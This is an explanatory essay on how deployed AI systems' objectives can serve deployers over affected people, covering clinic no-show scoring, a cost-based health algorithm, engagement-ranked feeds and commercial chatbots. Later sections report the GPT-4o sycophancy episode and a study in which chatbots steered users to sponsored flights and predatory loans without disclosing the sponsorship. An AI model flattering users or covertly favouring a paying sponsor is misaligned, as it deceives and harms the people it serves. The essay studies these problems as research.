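# Whose interests deployed AI systems serve, and how affected communities can check

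## What is an AI system's objective, and whose interests can it serve?

Hospitals, welfare offices, employers, schools and online platforms use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or guide decisions about people. A hospital may predict which patients will miss an appointment, a welfare office may flag claims as likely fraud, and a delivery platform may estimate the lowest pay a courier will accept for the next trip. Every system has an objective, which is what it was built or tuned to achieve. This includes both its stated purpose and the specific quantity it predicts or maximises. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system and decides its purpose. The affected community is the people whose lives the system's decisions shape, whether or not they use it themselves.

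A computer can only pursue an objective that someone has made measurable. In *The Political Economy of AI*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2024) adopts a standard textbook's definition of AI as the construction of systems that maximise a measurable reward. No single number measures health or a decent education, so designers pick a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. For example, they may use the cost of someone's care in place of how ill they are. The system does not account for whatever the proxy leaves out, and this omission matters more as the system gets better at optimising. In Kasy's example, software matches unemployed people to vacancies. If it maximises the share of proposed matches that end in a job, and the agency using it penalises people who refuse a match, it may steadily place workers in jobs below their skills.

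### From stated purpose to the manager's figures

Software that predicts missed appointments makes a good case study because it is ordinary and many clinics have it. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* (Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 142 health-care organisations use one commercial model alone. The model uses electronic health records to estimate the probability that a patient will not turn up.

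The stated purpose of a no-show score is to reduce the harm that missed appointments do. Hardly anyone objects to that, but it doesn't determine how a clinic will use the score. Staff can phone the people with high scores, remind them and ask whether they need transport or an interpreter. Or the clinic can overbook, giving one slot to two patients because it expects one to stay away. Overbooking gives other patients earlier care, as *Predicting Patient No-Shows in Community Health Clinics* (2023) points out, but it does nothing for the person who misses the visit, and it causes delay and stress when both patients arrive. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a comparison in which modest overbooking reduced unmet demand but added some overtime and waiting.

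Phone calls give more of the benefit to the patient. *Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) describes a randomised study at a US safety-net health system, which treats many poor and uninsured people. Schedulers phoned patients whose predicted risk of missing an appointment was 15 per cent or more. Those patients missed 33 per cent of appointments, compared with 36 per cent under standard care. Among Black patients, the figures were 36 and 42 per cent. Another US health system tried using its supplier's model for outreach but refused, on grounds of equity, to use it for overbooking.

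The next level of the objective, below the purpose, is the quantity that the system predicts. When Agovi and colleagues tested the commercial model on 92,457 patients of community clinics in north Texas, the outcome was either "no-show" or everything else. A patient who cancelled, or who came and left without seeing anyone, was therefore in the same category as one who completed the visit. That grouping makes sense for a clinic worried about patients who miss appointments without notice, but it hides the problem when a patient gives up after a long wait.

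An overbooking system also builds the day's schedule to minimise a quantity, usually "schedule cost", which *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) describes as a weighted sum of patients' waiting time, clinicians' idle time and clinicians' overtime. Minimising it tends to push the patients most likely to be absent into the double-booked slots or the ones just after, and those who do turn up then wait longer. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) studied a large specialty clinic whose Black patients had a higher risk of missing appointments. State-of-the-art scheduling made the Black patients in the data wait about 30 per cent longer than the others. Without needing to change the predictions, the researchers rewrote the objective to minimise waiting for whichever racial group would wait longest, instead of waiting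 overall. The gap disappeared and schedule cost stayed about the same. Versions that ignored race did not achieve both results.

Somebody must also decide how high a probability must be to act on, and that choice depends on a judgement about whose interests count. Suppose a slot holds one patient who will miss it with probability *p*, and the clinic is considering adding another who will certainly come. Let *I* measure how bad an empty slot is, and *W* how bad the wait is when two patients share one. Adding the second patient avoids an average harm of *pI* and causes an average harm of (1 − *p*)*W*, so it is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *I*). Two clinics with the same software and the same, equally accurate, *p* can therefore make different decisions. A clinic that treats the wait as a quarter as bad as an empty slot will double-book at any risk above 20 per cent, while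 one that treats it as three times as bad will double-book only above 75 per cent.

Setting thresholds for phone calls involves similar choices. In Texas, the model did better than phoning everyone or phoning no one only at some thresholds between 20 and 30 per cent, and its estimates were too low for non-Hispanic Black patients. A low estimate can mean that a patient misses a helpful call, but if the score is used for double-booking, the same error would spare the patient a double-booked slot.

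The last kind of objective is a figure that managers watch. *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* (Laverty, McCawley and colleagues, 2025) examined a 2024 pilot at a National Health Service (NHS) trust in England, where the figure was the non-attendance rate. Three of nine services cut it significantly in the first phase. But all three were running other schemes against non-attendance at the same time, and one had phoned only 3 per cent of the patients it could have, so the software may have contributed little to the improvement. The rate also has a more basic limitation. It counts appointments that patients miss without notice, so it improves equally when a call helps someone to attend and when it prompts them to cancel. A cancellation lets the clinic refill the slot, but the patient still hasn't received care.

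### Deployer, user and affected person

The NHS pilot also shows how many parties can separate an AI system's objective from the people it affects. A US supplier built the model and removed sex and ethnicity from it after concerns in the United States about bias. The trust, as deployer, bought the model off the shelf, supplied about a year and a half of local data for tuning, and chose a phone call as the response to a high score. The users were medical secretaries, clinic coordinators and clerks, and the people affected were patients, whose role was to answer the calls.

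The clerks had interests of their own. Laverty and colleagues watched them struggle with a new computer workflow after an hour of drop-in training, and many did not see the calls as part of their job. Services phoned between 3 and 39 per cent of eligible patients in the first phase. A survey of "user satisfaction" would have covered the clerks but not measured how patients fared. The distinction between users and affected people is easy to forget because a person who asks a chatbot for advice is both. In clinics, welfare offices and schools they are usually different people, and some of those affected, such as the patient who would have had the slot, may never come into contact with the system.

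### Three accounts of flourishing

Judging whether an objective matches people's interests requires a view of what those interests are. Flourishing means how well people's lives go by a standard they could endorse, which may differ from what they click on or buy. Philosophers and economists disagree about the standard, and what a community would measure depends on which one it uses.

Most economists measure welfare by how well a person's preferences are satisfied. Kasy writes this as *V* = max *u*(*c*), with *c* drawn from the set *C* of options open to a person. Their welfare *V* is the value they themselves place on the best of those options. A community that took this view would record what patients pick when they have real alternatives, such as an evening slot, a video call, or a longer wait for a nearer clinic. This approach has the advantage that nobody overrules the patient. But choices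 alone cannot show whether one person is better off than another, and they mislead when the options are poor. For example, if a patient misses three appointments because there is no bus, the data would look the same as if they did not want to come.

Wellbeing accounts concern how people feel or how they rate their lives. To apply them, the community would ask patients about pain, anxiety and satisfaction with life before and after the system is introduced, ideally comparing the answers with those of similar patients elsewhere. Such surveys can detect harms that people's choices don't reveal. But they can miss harms that people have adapted to, since someone who has gone without care for years may report being content.

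The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed the capability approach to assess what people are effectively able to do and be, given all the legal, social and economic constraints on them. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of central capabilities, including bodily health and control over one's environment, and argued that a just society owes everyone a threshold level of each. Sen declined to fix a list and left the choice to public discussion. At a clinic, the community would find out who could attend if they wanted to by checking how long the journey takes, whether an interpreter is available and whether employers dock pay. A patient with no bus would count as deprived, even though the preference data suggested indifference. Critics of Nussbaum's version usually object that whoever writes the list may know little about the lives it describes. In Sen's version, the community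 chooses which capabilities matter, but its members have to agree on them.

Even a small intervention can serve someone's interests on one of these accounts but not on another. A free taxi expands a patient's capabilities even if the patient stays at home. A nagging reminder may go against someone's preference, improve their health six months later, and leave their capabilities unchanged.

### Four patients and two places

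Suppose a care programme has two places and four candidates. Staff have scored each candidate's need, with higher numbers meaning greater need, and estimated the cost of their care.

| Patient | Need | Expected cost (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 9 |
| C | 7 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 7 |

Ranking by need gives the places to A and C, while ranking by cost gives them to B and D. Both lists would stay the same even if the software's predictions were perfect and every figure in the table turned out to be exactly right. Better data and algorithms would not change the lists in that case, because there would be no prediction error left to reduce.

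Ranking by cost is not foolish, and a widely used US health-care algorithm did rank patients that way. If the programme trims each participant's costs by a quarter, places for B and D save $4,000 while places for A and C save $1,750, and the payer could spend the difference on somebody else's care. Against that, A and C have a combined need of 15, and B and D only 8. (Neither column shows who would benefit most from a place. A may be too ill for the programme to help.)

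Combining need and cost in one score still requires a choice about how much weight each gets. Suppose the score is *w* × need + (1 − *w*) × cost, where *w* runs from 0 to 1. The places go to B and D when *w* is below 3/7, to B and C when it is between 3/7 and 1/2, to A and B when it is between 1/2 and 5/7, and to A and C when it is above 5/7. Patient records cannot determine the right value of *w*, because choosing it means deciding how many points of need are worth a thousand dollars.

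Standard fairness tests also don't establish whose interests a system serves. Many check whether people of equal "merit" get equal treatment across groups, with merit defined by the decision-maker's own aim. Kasy shows that when prediction is perfect, the profit-maximising rule always passes such tests, however unequal the result.

### Who chooses the objective

Kasy (2026) generalises from cases of this kind in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, a brief that builds on his 2025 book. He argues that applications of AI are typically controversial because people disagree about the goal itself. Researchers and journalists tend instead to treat trouble with AI as a failure to optimise, where the system had the right goal and missed it, or its designers measured the goal badly. A social media feed that maximises engagement, for example, may be working exactly as its owner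 wishes while it harms teenagers' mental health. Because people want different things and automated decisions create winners and losers, the important question is who gets to choose the goal.

Kasy argues that the choice falls to whoever controls data, computing power, expertise and energy, which he calls the means of prediction. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, he traces this to how performance grows with scale. Google DeepMind researchers estimated in 2022 that one part of a model's prediction error is inversely proportional to the model's size raised to the power 0.34, and another part to the amount of data raised to the power 0.28. By those estimates, a model ten times larger still has about 46 per cent of the size-related error. This favours whoever can spend most, and Kasy notes that OpenAI had raised $57.9 billion by early 2026, much of it for computing. Universities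 and non-profit groups could not keep up.

Kasy argues that giving individuals ownership of their data would not shift this control, because machine learning extracts patterns and hardly needs any one person's record. For example, patients might sell their health data to an insurer under perfect privacy protection. Once the insurer has learned which publicly visible traits predict a disease, it can refuse to cover anyone who has them, including people who never sold their data. Kasy therefore wants the people affected by the decisions to control the objectives collectively. He suggests panels chosen by lot, like juries, or "liquid democracy", in which people vote on an issue themselves or pass their vote to someone they trust.

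The research on missed appointments supports part of Kasy's claim. The dispute over overbooking is about aims, and changing the aim removed the racial gap. But many of these systems also fail at aims that clinic and patient share. *From prediction to practice* reports a trial in which a hospital phoned some of the patients its model flagged as likely to miss a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan. The patients it phoned missed 21.9 per cent of appointments, and those it did not phone missed 22.0 per cent. The commercial model in Texas scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Kasy supports the word "typically" with examples rather than a count of disputes, so it is safer to read him as identifying a neglected kind of problem than as showing that it is the most common.

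The claim about inputs also needs adjusting for smaller systems. The health system that refused to overbook had not built its model, but it controlled the appointment book and so decided what the scores were used for. Kasy himself says that outside language modelling, data will usually be scarcer than computing power, and hospitals hold the data. Patients are no better placed when a hospital has this control, but they may need to petition a local manager rather than a technology company.

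### Objections, and the trouble with "the affected"

A more conventional economist might object that firms use data, skilled staff and energy to make all sorts of products, and that customers who dislike a product can stop buying it. Kasy answers that the harms often fall on people who took no part in the sale, as in the insurer example, and that users cannot easily leave a dominant platform while everyone they know stays. Both of Kasy's points seem right, but they also apply to much corporate power that has nothing to do with AI.

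A more technical dispute is over how much people learn from knowing a system's objective. *The Means of Prediction*, a review in the activist publication Spring Magazine, praises the book for directing the public to what a system is designed to achieve and what information it uses, and away from the inner workings that only engineers need to understand. Tao (2026), in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, agrees that objectives are political but doubts that knowing them is enough. A neural network trained to predict exam results may rely on hidden proxies or accidental correlations that nobody could infer from its stated goal, and publishing its code would not reveal them. This seriously limits what a community can achieve by winning a say over the goal alone. Tao adds that the theory suits systems that score and rank people better than it suits systems that generate text and images,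 which can alter what citizens believe before they deliberate.

Perhaps nobody chooses the objective in a meaningful sense. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that competition could gradually push human influence out of the economy, culture and the state without a coordinated power grab, because institutions that resist lose ground to those that do not. Kasy's view is closer to this than his emphasis on choice suggests, since he thinks firms bound to maximise profit cannot be relied on to choose a different objective. They disagree over the remedy. If competition sets the objective, replacing one firm's decision-makers will achieve little unless its rivals face the same constraint.

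Kasy himself raises the hardest difficulty, which is that any assessment of social welfare needs a list of whose welfare counts. He asks whether that means citizens, residents, all living people, future generations or animals. Even at a single clinic the list is unclear. Phoning affects the people on the call sheet, while overbooking affects everyone in the waiting room, the staff who go home late, and strangers who get an earlier slot. Who is affected depends on what the clinic decides, so it cannot assemble the affected people and then let them decide. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Choosing a panel by lot does not solve it, because someone still has to choose the population to draw from.

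Then their interests have to be combined. Kasy uses a weighted sum, multiplying each person's gain or loss by a weight for that person and adding up the results to get the change in social welfare. He also suggests using the formula in reverse to find the weights that would justify what an institution already does. On the simple model of overbooking above, a clinic that double-books at a 20 per cent risk of a no-show has given patients' waiting a quarter of the weight of its own empty slots, whether or not anyone there thought about it. Patients can usefully point this out, although this calculation doesn't determine what the weight should be.

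Voting may not settle which objective a system should pursue. Geyiktepe, reporting on a talk that Kasy gave at Harvard Kennedy School, lists three rival aims for a university admissions algorithm: raising average test scores, promoting social mobility and correcting historical injustice. Voters could split into three equal groups. One ranks scores first, then mobility, then redress. Another ranks mobility first, then redress, then scores. The third ranks redress first, then scores, then mobility. Two-thirds of voters then prefer scores to mobility, two-thirds prefer mobility to redress, and two-thirds prefer redress to scores. If they vote on two aims and then on the winner against the third, whichever aim the chair leaves until last will win. Discussion can sometimes break such a cycle by bringing people's rankings closer together, which is a reason to choose a panel that meets and debates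 rather than a one-off poll.

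## How do the deployer's interests get into the objective?

A deployer's interests usually enter the objective through the choice of what to measure, rather than through an open statement of those interests. The easiest things to measure are often ones that already matter to the organisation, such as what a patient costs, how often people comment, or whether a customer pressed the thumbs-up button. A system that optimises such a measure well can serve the organisation at the expense of the people the system affects, whether or not anyone intended that.

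### Cost in place of illness

The US health-care algorithm that ranked patients by cost became a standard example after Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. By industry estimates, commercial tools of this type covered about 200 million people in the United States each year. Hospitals and insurers used them to pick patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complicated illnesses. The academic hospital that supplied the data automatically selected patients who scored in the top 3 per cent and prompted doctors to consider the programme for others above the 55th percentile.

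The manufacturer used cost as a measure of need. A hospital would like to know which patients will benefit most from the programme, but that is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without it. Hospitals therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Insurance claims put a dollar figure on every patient, so the manufacturer trained its algorithm to predict a patient's total medical spending in a year from claims for the year before. This was normal practice, and the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. The hospital also had its own financial interest in predicting spending, because the patients were in "risk-based" contracts, under which a hospital typically gains if their care costs less than expected and loses if it costs more.

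Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health records, which outside researchers rarely get. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26.3 per cent more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

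The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of them had insurance, so the researchers looked to other explanations, including transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but any accurate forecast of spending would understate how ill Black patients were.

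To estimate how this affected enrolment, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The 46.5 per cent figure depends on measuring need by the number of chronic conditions, so it is better evidence that the distortion was large than of what the correct share would be.

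Doctors had the final say over most enrolments but corrected little of this. The patients who enrolled were 19.2 per cent Black, compared with an expected 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9 per cent.

The researchers then trained three new algorithms on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table gives the results for the 3 per cent of patients each algorithm ranked highest.

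| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Selecting patients by predicted illness instead of predicted cost nearly doubles the share who are Black, but the selected patients account for 12.1 per cent of spending instead of 16.5 per cent. A programme meant to cut the payer's costs would therefore have about a quarter less spending to work on. Still, the payer's case for predicting cost was weaker than it looked, because these programmes do not reduce costs overall, according to Obermeyer and colleagues. They mainly prevent medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home.

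When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Predicting an index that combined health and cost, instead of cost alone, cut that excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The manufacturer and the unpaid researchers agreed to keep working on a better version and planned to release improvements later. The test on the company's data did not measure whether any patient's care changed.

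*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a later method for catching such problems before anyone builds a full model, by comparing possible outcomes. In a test on 1,024 patient records, about 3 per cent of the available data, the method identified which of the three outcomes in the table would produce the least bias.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the same programme and examines which facts about patients a model should use when it predicts a proxy. Adding more facts can make the model worse at ranking patients by need. For example, living near a specialist may raise someone's spending without making them any sicker, so including it could improve the cost forecast but worsen the ranking.

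Ordinary quality checks would not have helped much either. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a reliable and well-measured quantity.

### Ranking a feed by engagement

A hospital that predicts cost can at least argue that sicker people tend to cost more. Social media companies often start instead from a figure that matters to the business. Nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion revenue in 2020 came from selling its users' attention to advertisers, so the company had good reason to keep people active.

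The usual process, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, is to remove clearly illegal material, gather a set of candidate posts, rank them, and insert advertisements among them. "Keep people entertained" is too vague to rank anything. Platforms therefore predict engagement, meaning actions such as liking, sharing or replying to a post. A typical score is

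score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

where each *p* is the predicted probability that this user will take a particular action and each *w* is the number of points the company gives that action. In April 2023, Twitter predicted ten types of engagement, including replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Meta, which owns Facebook, says in *Facebook Feed AI system* that its predictions help select the content users are "most likely to engage with".

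The weights can change which posts you see first. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* that Twitter, now called X, has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Suppose one post has a 10 per cent chance of a like from you and a 0.1 per cent chance of a reply, and another has a 3 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply. With weights of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply, the first post scores 0.127 and the second scores 0.30, so you see the second one first, whereas equal weights would reverse the order.

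Facebook's weights became public through internal documents. In January 2018 the company changed the goal of its News Feed to "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passively consuming media was worse for wellbeing than interacting with other people. He said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. The Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that the documents also showed a commercial reason. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

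Facebook's new formula gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. According to an internal note from December 2017, reported by CNN Business, staff asked how to use rigorous research to set the weights in little over a month. Facebook replied that the change was based on a significant amount of research and that it had tested several versions.

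The change worked for the business. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 found that the number of daily users had mostly improved. In surveys that summer, however, many users said the quality of their feeds had got worse. Political parties also told Facebook's researchers that attacks now travelled further than anything else. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Parties and publishers had their own reasons to blame Facebook, and the company argued that political divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. But its own data scientists reached a similar conclusion about the weight on reshares.

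Starting in 2017, Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes, as Merril and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. In 2019 the company dropped a proposal to reduce that weight, but in 2020 it cut the weight to one and a half likes, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*.

The clearest evidence about motive concerns a fix that Facebook already had. Its data scientists had found that the algorithm gave a post more prominence if it predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would share or comment on it. Reducing this boost for civic and health information helped limit false content in early tests, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed extending it. Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but Stepanov wrote in her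 memo of the meeting, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." He was judging improvements by their effect on MSI, a metric he had introduced in the name of wellbeing. Hagey and Horwitz report that in August 2021 Facebook announced a partial move in the direction she had proposed, for political content.

### What users say they want

These documents reveal more about Facebook's managers than about whether people would have chosen a different feed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users to install a browser extension, which collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers separately gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.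 Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

Milli and colleagues express the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the answers for the chronological tweets varied. Compared with those tweets, the algorithm's choices expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24 SD. They also left readers feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17 SD. For political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75 SD. Participants rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the chronological ones, but rated its choices as a whole slightly higher, by 0.06 SD. The experiment therefore supports a narrower complaint than critics often make,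 which is that engagement ranking gave people political material they did not want, even though they did not object to the feed in general.

Epstein and colleagues compared feeds with people's values rather than with their opinions of individual posts. In September and October 2024, they collected the feeds of 715 US users of X and used software to label the values expressed in each post, such as tradition or caring for others. Posts from the accounts users followed reflected the users' stated values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the correlation between users' values and what the algorithm promoted was −0.15.

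The mismatch probably arises because people reply to posts they object to, and X weights replies heavily. Participants' likes and reposts matched their values, but their replies matched much less well. The evidence for this mechanism is thin, since it comes from 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say it still needs a causal test. Their replication also found a slightly positive match for Republicans, so the mismatch may mostly affect Democrats.

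A defender of engagement ranking could reply that what people say they want is not a reliable guide to their wellbeing either, and Milli and colleagues found some support for this. They reordered each participant's roughly twenty tweets to put the ones the person said they wanted first. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Giving people a feed that agrees with them may not make them or their politics any better off, even if they ask for it. The researchers got a better result when they broke ties between equally wanted tweets by ranking the less hostile ones higher. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side, but it required someone to decide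 that hostility was bad.

Clicks and survey answers don't measure whether a person's life went better over the following months. Milli and colleagues studied people at a single moment, and their participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. They also cite an experiment of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram, in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on how people felt about political opponents. The gap between stated preferences and engagement is still useful evidence against the claim that a platform simply gives people what they want.

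### Training an assistant on approval

Assistants such as ChatGPT can learn more directly, from whether the user liked the answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this went wrong in an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its answers were geared too much towards pleasing the user. They flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

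Like other companies, OpenAI first trains a model on large amounts of text and then on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

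Suppose someone shows the assistant a weak business plan. An honest reply might score 0.8 on the other signals and 0.5 on expected approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *v* and the other signals share the remaining 1 − *v*, the flattering reply gets the higher total whenever *v* is more than one-third. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants flattery. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that the thumbs signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

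Before the launch, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, and in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on ratings, preferences between answers and usage, and a model that wins approval by flattery should do well on all three.

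At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A post on OpenAI's community forum, also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the statement, in which OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block future launches over behavioural problems even when the metrics looked good. All of this is the company's own account, and a company would rather admit to a mistake than to a commercial motive. But OpenAI quickly withdrew the version even though early users had liked it, which does suggest a mistake.

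### When a sponsor pays

Advertising gives an assistant's owner a more obvious reason to put its own interests first. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue from them within six weeks, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). Google had already extended advertising to the desktop version of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, in May 2025. As of May 2026, advertisements could appear below ChatGPT's responses for people on its Free and Go plans, according to OpenAI documentation cited in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). The greater risk is that companies will start to sell influence over what the assistant recommends, since an advertisement below an answer need not affect the answer.

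In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models would respond to that arrangement. They set the models up as flight-booking assistants, with background instructions that suggested but did not require favouring airlines that paid the company a commission. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model could offer a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1, 37 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it to 64 per cent of users who seemed well off and 49 per cent of those who seemed poor.

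To find out what drove these choices, the researchers varied the commission from 1 to 20 per cent and the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000. They then fitted the equation

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(*c* − *s*)/*m* + γ*rs*

where *c* is the price of the cheap flight, *s* the price of the sponsored one, *m* the user's wealth and *r* the commission rate. The constant α captures a model's general leaning towards the sponsor, β its sensitivity to the user's loss, and γ its sensitivity to the company's gain. Most models had a moderate or strong leaning towards the sponsor and took some account of the user's loss. They responded less consistently to the size of the commission. This looks more like compliance with a hint than a calculation of profit, although a model that nearly always recommends the sponsor has little room to do so more often when the commission rises.

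Other tests by Wu and colleagues were closer to ordinary deception. When a user asked to book with a particular airline, models often brought up a sponsored alternative. In about 65 per cent of those cases they did not disclose the sponsorship, though they did not state false facts about the flights. GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory loan 71 per cent of the time. Explicit instructions to act only in the customer's interest made most models favour users more, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsor more often than without them, in many cases more than 90 per cent of the time.

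The results show that a company could easily steer its assistant this way, but not that any company does, because the researchers wrote these instructions themselves. The models differed widely, which suggests that training can make an assistant more resistant to such instructions. Newer models may behave differently from the ones tested.

Users have some defence. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the flight test on ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, adding requests that an ordinary user could make. The most effective request reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average for the open-source models and eliminated them for OpenAI's. But a person has to suspect a problem before making such a request. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot.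 They had secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled how often people chose those books.

Some favouritism may arise without anyone intending it. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026) asked models to rank AI products and compared their answers with the products' benchmark results. On average, models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified. This effect is small and could come from the models' training text as easily as from anyone's decision.

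### Measurement errors and conflicts of interest

Kasy distinguishes badly measured goals from disputed ones, which separates honest measurement errors from conflicts of interest. But the harm can look the same from outside, and a deployer's intentions are hard to prove. A more practical test is what happens once the deployer knows about the problem and has a workable alternative. If it would gain from switching, or lose nothing important, the problem was probably an error. If it keeps the old measure because the better one would lose it money or slow its growth, there is a conflict of interest.

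By this test, the GPT-4o update was mostly an error, since OpenAI withdrew a version that had tested well with users. Facebook's reshare formula may have begun as an error, because staff had to set the weights quickly. It had become a conflict by April 2020, when Zuckerberg knew of a fix and made its use conditional on engagement. The sponsored flights involve a conflict from the start, because the assistant already has both prices and more accurate data would not change its recommendation.

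The health-care algorithm is harder to classify. The manufacturer cooperated, which suggests an error, but the cost measure also suited organisations that wanted to control spending, and the replacement index still included cost. An error that suits the deployer can last for years because nobody inside the organisation has much reason to look for it. Welfare-fraud scoring could also combine error and self-interest, since a false alarm may harm the claimant far more than the office. Uber's pricing is closer to a plain conflict of interest, because a larger margin for the company can mean lower pay for drivers.

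Evidence alone can often fix an error. Obermeyer and colleagues showed the manufacturer a better quantity to predict, and it had the data and skill to try it. But a conflict needs a change in what the deployer stands to gain or in who makes the decision. For example, a regulator could ban payment for recommendations or fine companies that hide it, or people outside the company could have the power to block a change. Wu and colleagues note that US regulators already treat it as deceptive to present a paid ranking as objective. More research would have done little for Facebook's users in 2020, because the company's own staff had already identified the problem, tested a remedy and taken it to the chief executive.

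## How can outsiders tell what a system is optimising?

Outsiders know how Facebook weighted reshares because internal documents became public. Most affected people have no such documents and have to infer a system's objective from its decisions. A courier sees which trips a platform offers, and a patient knows whether they got a phone call. Inferring the objective is hard even with plenty of data, because different objectives can lead to the same decisions.

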